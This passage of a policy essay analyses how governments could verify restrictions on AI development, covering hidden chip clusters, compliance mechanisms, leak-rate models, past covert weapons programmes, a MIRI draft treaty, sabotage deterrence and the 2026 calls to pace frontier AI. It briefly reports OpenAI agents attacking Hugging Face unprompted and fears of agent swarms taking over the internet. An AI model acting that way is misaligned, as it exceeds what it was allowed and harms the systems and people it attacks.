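That leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them too, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is still ten times as many chips as xAI put in its data centre in 2024. The missing chips are probably spread among many owners, but investigators couldn't confirm that from the sales records alone. If smugglers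 took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, those chips could fill 14 sites of 10,000 each.

New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that officials could track each one from the factory to a registered data centre and, if necessary, halt production. Officials would need to search only for chips sold before the rule began. A country acting alone could register chips as they arrived, but it couldn't inspect a factory in Taiwan without Taiwan's consent. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which are far more numerous and which a small group might use instead.

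Spending is a useful clue to large projects. At roughly $30,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips cost $300 million before anyone pays for a building or electricity. A company that spends this much has to explain it to lenders, auditors and tax officials, but a state can put the same sum in a secret defence budget. Small projects are also harder to find this way, because eight H100s cost about $240,000, which a few well-paid programmers could raise among themselves.

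A small group is more likely to rent chips, but renting may make it easier to catch. The credit card and cloud account in Koonin's example would give the cloud company a record of who paid, how many chips they used and for how long. Scher points out that cloud companies already offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Forbidden research would be harder to detect than mining because it can look much like permitted research. A foreign cloud company also might not cooperate.

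Published research can provide evidence of a secret project, and so can a sudden stop in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. If several well-known AI researchers stopped publishing at the same time, investigators might draw a similar conclusion. Watching for such gaps would work less well for companies, which already keep much of their research secret.

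Some people who continue AI research might publish it because they oppose the ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. Inspectors could also test new products for abilities that the permitted methods and chips don't explain. But researchers can't predict a model's abilities well from what went into it, so a surprising result would justify little more than further questions.

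A group that downloads an open-weight model and modifies it at home, without telling anyone, gives investigators almost none of this evidence.

### Twenty-eight mechanisms and six layers

Scher's paper on research restrictions lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. He had three kinds of violator in mind: a state with secret data centres, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources. He expects the last group to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a completely new approach to AI.

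The mechanisms fall into four groups, and most of them assume that officials already know where to look:

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Use against ten people with their own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants | Some, if there is a lead |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, record-keeping | None, because the group has not declared itself |
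| Check declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, limits on which models a chip can run | None, unless the group also uses monitored chips |
| Limit what spreads | 3 | Keeping advanced models and methods secret | Some, because the group has less to build on |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects. Interviews and search warrants have precedents in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors to question staff and any member state to request an inspection of another's facilities at short notice, though none has ever done so. Scher also lists lie detectors but notes that scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

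Sting operations work better against small groups than most of the other methods do. A group of ten may need to recruit an expert or rent chips, and the person it approaches could be an undercover police officer. A sting wouldn't work against a group of friends who already have everything they need. Police also have to avoid persuading someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed.

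For known organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. Software could review a company's code and report only whether it found a violation, so inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. American nuclear plants have had full-time government inspectors since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. He also recommends checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might invent a method on a small cluster but need a large, monitored one to get the full benefit, and inspectors could detect the method there.

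This check would stop a group from using its discovery on the largest clusters, but the group could still publish the discovery or take it to another country.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Three involve equipment:

- AI chips could have built-in security features that record what they do.
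- Separate devices could sample the data that chips exchange.
- Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, and inspectors could compare it with what the declared work should need.

The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

The equipment is mostly not ready. Baker and colleagues think a state could get around it until engineers have solved a long list of problems and independent experts have tried to defeat it. Even the external devices would leave a margin of error, so they suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That share could still be a lot of computing, since 1% of a cluster of 100,000 chips is equivalent to 1,000 chips.

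Governments could start using the layers that rely on people much sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that spies, whistleblowers and interviews could be in use within a year. But Baker and colleagues caution that how well these methods work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

Baker and colleagues limited their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. The external devices wouldn't help with a group of ten that has its own chips, because officials wouldn't know where to install them. Built-in chip features might help with future chips, but not with most of those already sold. The other three layers rely on people, so they are weakest when a project involves only a few.

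### How long a group can keep a secret

A simple model can show how much the number of people matters. Suppose each member has a probability r of exposing the project in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that members act independently. A project with n members then stays secret for t years with probability:

(1 − r)^(n × t)

If each person has a 1% chance per year of revealing the secret, ten people have a 74% chance of keeping it for three years, since 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. A hundred people have a 5% chance, and a thousand have almost none.

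The 1% is only an illustration. In a study of conspiracy theories, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated far lower rates from three real secrets that came out:

- the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013;
- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis;
- faulty forensic work at the FBI.

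For the FBI case, Grimes assumed that about 500 people knew for six years and that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by then. The rate that gives an even chance is close to 0.69/(500 × 6), or 0.023% a year. His own figure is 0.0245%, because his formula is slightly different. The surveillance programme gave his lowest rate, about 0.0004%. Putting these rates into the simple model gives the chance of keeping a secret for three years:

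| Members | r = 1% | r = 0.0245% (FBI) | r = 0.0004% (surveillance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 5% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 48% | 99% |

Depending on the value of r, a project of a thousand people could be almost certain to be exposed or almost certain to stay secret. The rule that big secrets always come out therefore depends on a value that nobody has measured for AI research.

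Grimes deliberately chose low rates to show that large conspiracies fail even under generous assumptions. He assumed that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about the surveillance programme. If only 1,000 knew, the rate would be about 30 times higher. But he could study only secrets that came out, which probably pushes his estimates up.

A government can also change r by paying for information and protecting people who provide it, or by passing a law that punishes everyone who took part, which can frighten members into silence. Members' beliefs also affect r. Someone who joined an illegal project for money may report it for a larger sum, while someone who believes the project will save the world probably won't.

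Ten people have at least a 74% chance of keeping the secret at every rate in the table. A government would need to raise r to about 2.3% to have an even chance of exposing them within three years.

Frontier models have so far needed much larger teams. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many people who would notice a secret project, such as construction workers and suppliers. At the FBI rate, a team as large as Gemini's would have a 40% chance of keeping a secret for three years.

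AI could shrink these teams. If automated researchers let ten people do the work of a hundred, the chance of keeping a project secret for three years at r = 1% rises from 5% to 74%. Investigators would then have to rely more on finding the chips, and small clusters are difficult to find.

### Three programmes that stayed secret

Past secret programmes give some idea of how realistic the model is. The three below used biology or chemistry, which leave different traces from AI research, but they involved groups of very different sizes:

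| Programme | Size | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | At least 50,000 staff | About 15 years | A senior scientist's defection |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | A small part of a cult with around 10,000 Japanese followers | About five years | The group's own attacks |
| He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, China | A small research team | About 20 months | A journalist and He's own announcement |

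The Soviet Union created Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974, soon after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes 52 sites that claimed to do civilian biotechnology, though civilian work never made up much more than 15% of what any of them did. The defence ministry's own laboratories probably employed 15,000 people.

Western governments learned the truth after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a second senior official, Kanadjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had broken the treaty. The official records are still secret. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), nearly everything outsiders know comes from former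 staff.

Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, 50,000 people would have only about a 5% chance of keeping a secret for 15 years. The model overstates the risk of exposure, because 50,000 was the peak number of staff and many employees knew little about the wider programme. Soviet citizens also couldn't easily travel or speak to foreigners. An AI company in a democracy would have much less control over its staff.

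The model also assumes that a leak is enough to expose a project, which wasn't true in the Soviet case. In April 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a magazine reported a release from the laboratory that November. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. They did not admit the accident for 13 years.

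Davis argues that Western governments had stopped looking for secret biological weapons programmes. After the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, they closed intelligence desks and moved or retired their experts. In 1979 a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Bill Joy later held up the American decision as a model for relinquishment, but in the years after it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest programme of its kind. Other countries' public response to one country's restraint can therefore be very different from what they do in secret.

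Biopreparat's buildings were visible, but satellites wouldn't have shown what happened inside them. Large data centres present the same problem, which is why many of Scher's mechanisms apply to sites that officials already know about.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make weapons in about 1990. In June 1994 it killed eight people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, and the police at first suspected a local man who had reported the attack. In March 1995 it released the gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Police raided its buildings two days later.

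Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack is famous, but CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) notes that the cult's earlier attacks and weapons work are much less well known. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that its attempt to make biological weapons failed. The CNAS study drew on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, so investigators learned most of the story from people they had already caught.

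Aum had many members, large buildings and a production plant, so the police had much more to find than they would with a small AI group. They had begun to suspect the cult before the subway attack but moved slowly, which commentators often blame on the strong legal protection Japan gave religious organisations. The police raided Aum two days after the attack. If a secret AI project could cause a catastrophe, a raid that late would be no use.

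He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, led a team that edited the genes of human embryos. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* reports that he claimed a hospital's ethics committee had approved the work in March 2017, but the hospital denied this and said that someone had forged the signatures. He probably also kept many of the fertility clinic's staff uninformed. *Biotechnological challenges* reports that seven couples took part.

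The secret came out on 25 November 2018, after the twin girls had been born. A journalist reported on an entry in a public register of medical trials, and He Jiankui announced the birth on YouTube. A Chinese court later convicted him and two colleagues.

People outside the team also knew. *Making sense of it all* describes a "circle of trust", a substantial number of people around the world whom He Jiankui had told about the experiment. None of them went public, although doing so early enough might have prevented at least one of the pregnancies. Most worked outside his organisation, so they had no employer's complaints procedure to use.

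In the model, these outsiders should have made exposure more likely. They didn't, which suggests that r depends heavily on whether people think reporting is their job and know whom to tell. He also wanted recognition, as many scientists do, so he eventually revealed the work himself. An AI researcher who wanted recognition might publish too, but other people could use the method as soon as it appeared.

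These three cases may make secret projects look easier to find than they are, since we know about them only because they were exposed. Any groups that kept their secrets are missing from the comparison.

### False alarms

Investigators who can't wait for an insider to come forward have to search, and most of the organisations they search will be innocent. Suppose a country has 10,000 organisations with enough computing equipment to be worth checking, and ten of them run covert projects. Officials combine power records, chip purchases and hiring data into a screen that catches 80% of the covert projects and wrongly flags 2% of the other organisations.

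The screen catches eight of the ten secret projects. It also flags 2% of the 9,990 innocent organisations, or about 200. Only 8 of the 208 flagged organisations, about 4%, are breaking the law.

The error rates are invented, since nobody has built and tested such a screen, but any search for something rare has this problem. To get as many true alarms as false ones, officials would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.08%.

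They could instead check the 208 organisations again with a different method. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first method's, it would leave about six real projects and four false alarms. The list would contain a much smaller share of false alarms, but the officials would now miss almost four of the ten projects instead of two. The mistakes might also be related. A university that uses a lot of power for climate modelling probably owns a lot of chips as well, so both checks could flag it.

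A screen produces fewer false alarms when it starts with fewer suspects. If a register of chips cut the 10,000 organisations to 500 and kept all ten covert projects on the list, the original screen would flag eight real projects and about ten innocent organisations. Searching for smaller clusters increases the number of suspects. If officials had to screen a million businesses to find the same ten projects, they would flag 20,000 innocent ones.

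Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in stages. They could ask for an explanation, then investigate one site or activity more closely, and only then demand more intrusive access. In an emergency they could require an organisation to switch off its chips while they investigated. Most of the 200 innocent organisations could probably clear themselves at the first stage by showing what their chips were for. But asking for an explanation also alerts a guilty organisation, which may then have time to destroy evidence.

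### Warrants, privacy and surveillance at home

An American judge generally needs "probable cause" to issue a search warrant. Courts don't define this as a percentage, but a 4% chance that an organisation is breaking the law would almost certainly fall short. About 60% of the organisations left on the list after the second check are guilty, which might be enough if officials could also explain what was suspicious about each one.

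A government could avoid some of these difficulties by licensing data centres on condition that they agree in advance to inspections, as nuclear plants do. This would cover companies and large sites without treating anyone as a suspect. It would not cover people who never apply for a licence, and the police would still need evidence against them to search their homes.

The money is probably a smaller problem than the intrusion. If each of the 208 investigations took one official three months, 52 people could finish them in a year. Even a small country could afford that. The innocent organisations would lose time, have trade secrets exposed and face rumours that they were under investigation. Investigating 20,000 false alarms at the same rate would take 5,000 people a year.

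The number of people under surveillance rises quickly as the size limit falls. At 10 MW, officials would need to watch at most 1,325 data centres worldwide, if the estimate is right. At 0.1 MW, there could be 30,000, along with many ordinary businesses that use as much power. To catch a group running a downloaded model on a few chips, officials might have to monitor what people do on their own computers.

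Scher's list includes some methods that would come close to this. One is to scan all requests to AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan requests for other kinds of misuse. But running a model takes few chips, so this method would give real confidence only if it covered almost every cluster. Other methods include putting monitoring software on researchers' work devices or requiring researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones.

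He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues share the concern and advise against developing better lie detectors, which would make interviews more useful but which governments could easily abuse. They also want several parties to approve any action against a violator when the same technology can both detect a violation and shut down the chips. In a country that acts alone, those parties would have to be domestic, such as courts and an independent regulator.

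Automated monitoring reduces the number of officials who see private information, but someone still decides what counts as forbidden research, and an automated system can apply a bad definition to everyone at once. The definition would probably have to change as methods improved, so researchers might avoid permitted work that seemed close to what was forbidden.

A reporting scheme intrudes much less, because officials investigate only what someone has reported. Scher notes that the American financial regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he also suggests offering asylum to foreign whistleblowers and their families. If the offender were a group of ten people with a few chips, a fine might recover almost nothing, so the government would have to fund the reward itself. The reward would also have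 to be large enough to tempt one of ten people who had agreed to break the law together.

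## How a country could restrict AI without falling behind

Researchers, AI companies and governments have suggested several ways to slow AI without handing an advantage to a rival. Most of them deal with the competitive argument and do little about secret projects:

| Proposal | Would it prevent a loss of advantage? | Would it stop secret projects at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend part of a lead on caution | Yes, for some months | No |
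| Promise restraint if rivals do the same | Yes, if they accept and keep their word | No |
| Agree on limits and verify them | Yes, if inspectors catch cheating in time | Mostly the large ones |
| Control the supply of chips | Partly, because a lead lasts longer | Only those that need many new chips |
| Threaten to sabotage a rival's project | Yes, if the rival believes the threat | No |
| Pay for safer research instead of restricting AI | Yes, because nobody has to stop | No, though it may help people defend against them |

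### Spending part of a lead

A leading country can slow down alone for as long as its lead lasts, which depends partly on how much its followers rely on copying it. Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, buying training data once it gets cheaper, and using methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of about seven.

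That estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP calculated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about half.

A rough check gives a similar answer. If developers' compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better methods make it go three times as far, the combined improvement is 12.3-fold a year. A 16-fold advantage is then worth:

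ln 16 / ln 12.3 ≈ 1.1 years, or 13 months

If methods improve tenfold a year, the same advantage amounts to a lead of only nine months. If American developers gave up half their compute, the formula implies that their lead would shrink by ln 2 / ln 12.3 ≈ 0.28 years, or a little over three months.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China. That seems reasonable for a modest slowdown, but there is little evidence on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Recent changes at Anthropic and OpenAI may provide a better test. Both companies now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around its safeguards. If the safeguards keep working and Chinese models still keep up,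 distillation mattered less than ChinaTalk argues.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies test new models for longer before releasing them. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy in the meantime, so the gap might hardly change. But the companies would still build more capable models and could use them internally. The rule would give people more time to prepare for a model's release without slowing its development.

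Controlling the supply of chips makes a lead last longer. In an essay on AI leadership, Anthropic argues that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to close one large gap in its export rules that had let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

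So the policy that makes it easier for the United States to slow down alone also makes it harder to reach an agreement with China. Some people think it could help with both. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage over China. But a government could keep extending its lead without ever using it to slow down and manage those risks.

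### Promises that depend on a rival

A country that doesn't want to slow down alone can promise to do so if its rivals do the same. If they refuse, the country loses little, because it continues its research as before.

Such a promise could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked example with L = 10, each country did better by racing, whatever its rival did. But if each is certain that the other will match its choice, it has to choose between mutual restraint, worth 6, and mutual racing, worth 2. That certainty is hard to achieve because a country that only pretended to restrain its research, while its rival really did, would get 8.5.

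AI companies and their staff have asked for this kind of arrangement. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a real slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", and a way for each to check that the others had stopped (Council on Foreign Relations). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination (IFP). They also called for a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

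If a country expects others to refuse, it can easily offer to stop AI research on the condition that everyone else stops too. The offer would be more convincing if it specified which rivals have to join, what work has to stop, and what evidence of compliance would be enough.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a country would gain G by secretly breaking an agreement. If inspectors detect the breach, the country loses that gain and also suffers a penalty, P, such as sanctions. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth on average:

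(1 − p) × G − p × P

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which means:

p > G/(G + P)

| Gain from cheating (G) | Penalty (P) | Detection must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% |

Inspectors can miss most violations and still deter them if the penalty is large, but they have to catch nearly every one if the prize for cheating is large and the penalty is small. An official who thinks superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world will value that prize very highly, so the belief that makes people want to race also makes an agreement harder to enforce.

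The threat of a renewed race can deter cheating without a formal penalty. In the example with L = 10, undetected cheating raises a country's payoff from 6 to 8.5, so G is 2.5. If its rival finds out and starts racing again, both get 2, so P is 4. The threat is enough if the chance of detection is above 2.5/6.5, or 38%.

Small groups are harder to deter. If each member has a 1% chance per year of exposing the secret, a group of ten has a 26% chance of exposure within three years. The penalty would then have to be at least 2.8 times the gain to deter them. At the leak rate Grimes estimated from the FBI case, the chance of exposure is below 1%, and the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain. Even a long prison sentence might not deter people who believe in the project.

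The formula also assumes that detection comes early enough to cancel the gain. That requires:

time to detect + time to respond < time to finish the project

If inspectors need three months to notice a secret training run and governments need another four to stop it, the whole response takes about 210 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 290 days on 10,000 H100s, so governments would stop it more than two months before it finished. On 100,000 H100s, the same run takes about 29 days and would finish about six months before they could stop it.

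### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft a full agreement meant to meet these conditions. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it, and they want to halt progress toward it, possibly for decades, until researchers have solved that problem.

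They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. Their draft therefore has the two countries lead a coalition that nearly every other state would join. Its executive council would start with only those two as members.

The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use. The last column applies the H100 speed used earlier to a cluster of 16 chips:

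| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

These limits are strict enough that training DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models.

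The coalition would also prohibit any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Officials would have to locate existing chips as well as track new ones, and inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the chips.

The draft's most controversial part would ban research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better methods would make the compute limits less effective, and one big discovery could do so suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

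Inspectors would look for illegal research through interviews, whistleblowers and checks on permitted training runs. Countries outside the agreement would face limits on chip imports. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members could first use diplomacy and sanctions, then eventually disrupt the project by other means.

Critics of such plans worry about who would control them. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a similar proposal called Plan A, and asked what would stop the people who set the speed of AI from abusing that power. They also imagined police raiding homes to find illegal data centres. One reader replied that officials could shut a data centre and send its staff home without arresting anyone.

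Scher and colleagues argue that having no agreement would be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also suggest limiting each authority's powers and making its work transparent. Their comparison should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will ever arrive will see only new surveillance.

Another problem is that the chips would still exist. A country that threw out the inspectors could start a large training run the same day. Other countries would notice immediately, but 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in only a month, which leaves very little time for sanctions to work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend this time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could still use current AI. They are optimistic that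 strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, though this depends heavily on governments acting fast.

They also concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. So they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, and adding restrictions as governments become more concerned. But the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to track, and states may build secret facilities in the meantime.

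### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals may deter each other from building superintelligence without a treaty. A state that saw a rival getting close could secretly sabotage the project, attack its computers openly, or bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build it. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive. They also recommend keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and making more AI chips at home.

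In the worked example, the threat of sabotage could change a country's decision. At L = 10, racing alone is worth 8.5 and mutual restraint is worth 6. If sabotage has a probability q of wiping out the lone racer's prize of 10, racing alone is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 1.5. Restraint is better once q is above 25%, even if the sabotage does no other damage.

The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't require countries to trust each other, which is an advantage over a treaty. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten those projects only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

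GPT-6 Astra's success in the British cyber tests makes sabotage by hacking look more realistic than it did when Hendrycks and colleagues were writing. But defenders can use the same models, and nobody knows which side will benefit more.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. They say that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's projects, and that they want to turn this into a stable arrangement that avoids conflict. That is a fair answer to the charge of warmongering, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be stable. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was close to success, or hold back until it was too late.

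The threat of sabotage also does little to help a country that restricts AI on its own. If the country stops building frontier models, it may lose the cyber capabilities it would need to sabotage anyone else's. And no state can threaten a project it hasn't found, so MAIM has almost no effect on a small secret group.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

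Amodei didn't propose to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
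3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what others did. The second and third depend on other people.

He thought a slowdown that bought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the American lead. If a critical capability is 12 months away at full speed, American companies working at half speed would reach it in 24 months and gain the extra year. But a Chinese company seven months behind and working at full speed would get there in 19. It would stay behind only if it worked at less than 79% of full speed. This helps explain why Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft and distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*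 reports.

Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk named no policy.

Some critics doubted Amodei's motives or his right to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and asked why the industry should police itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had raised a similar suspicion in June, because Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it called for a slowdown. A leading company does gain if everyone else slows down. That is a reason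 to have independent people check the slowdown, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

A speed limit on AI would also be hard to enforce. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pausing". Officials could limit something they can count, such as compute, but companies would then try to get more out of each chip.

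The Toda Peace Institute objected to an earlier essay by Amodei, arguing that coordination among democracies can't deal with a worldwide danger. It wants the United Nations to take up verification, and an international body to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Such a body would have wider support than a group of rich democracies, but it would still need the consent of the United States and China.

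Both governments reacted badly to Amodei's essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* saw an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei had paired his call for cooperation with tighter chip controls.

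American voters were more sympathetic. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked in November for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside companies. He also wanted rules to pace the frontier and speed limits to prevent fully automated AI development. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. The blogger thezvi welcomed this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but wrote that, to protect their trade secrets, companies weren't giving evaluators the full access of an employee.

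Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country paused together. thezvi therefore wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Other governments would then know whether he opposes a pause only because he fears China or would oppose one in any case.

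### Talks between the United States and China

Despite their public statements, the United States and China have started to talk about AI risks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

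The channel is meant for cases like the Hugging Face attack, where an AI system does something its developer didn't intend. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested that one government might notify the other if an AI agent broke into computers in either country or shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

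On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had begun their dialogue on AI. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue, but warned against illusions about how much the two countries disagree.

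Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

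BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This claim deserves caution because the article gave no details of the guardrails and the claim is hard to reconcile with the other reports. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue by the November deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

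Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI development. A warning channel helps after something has gone wrong, and a country can use it without slowing its own development. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop.

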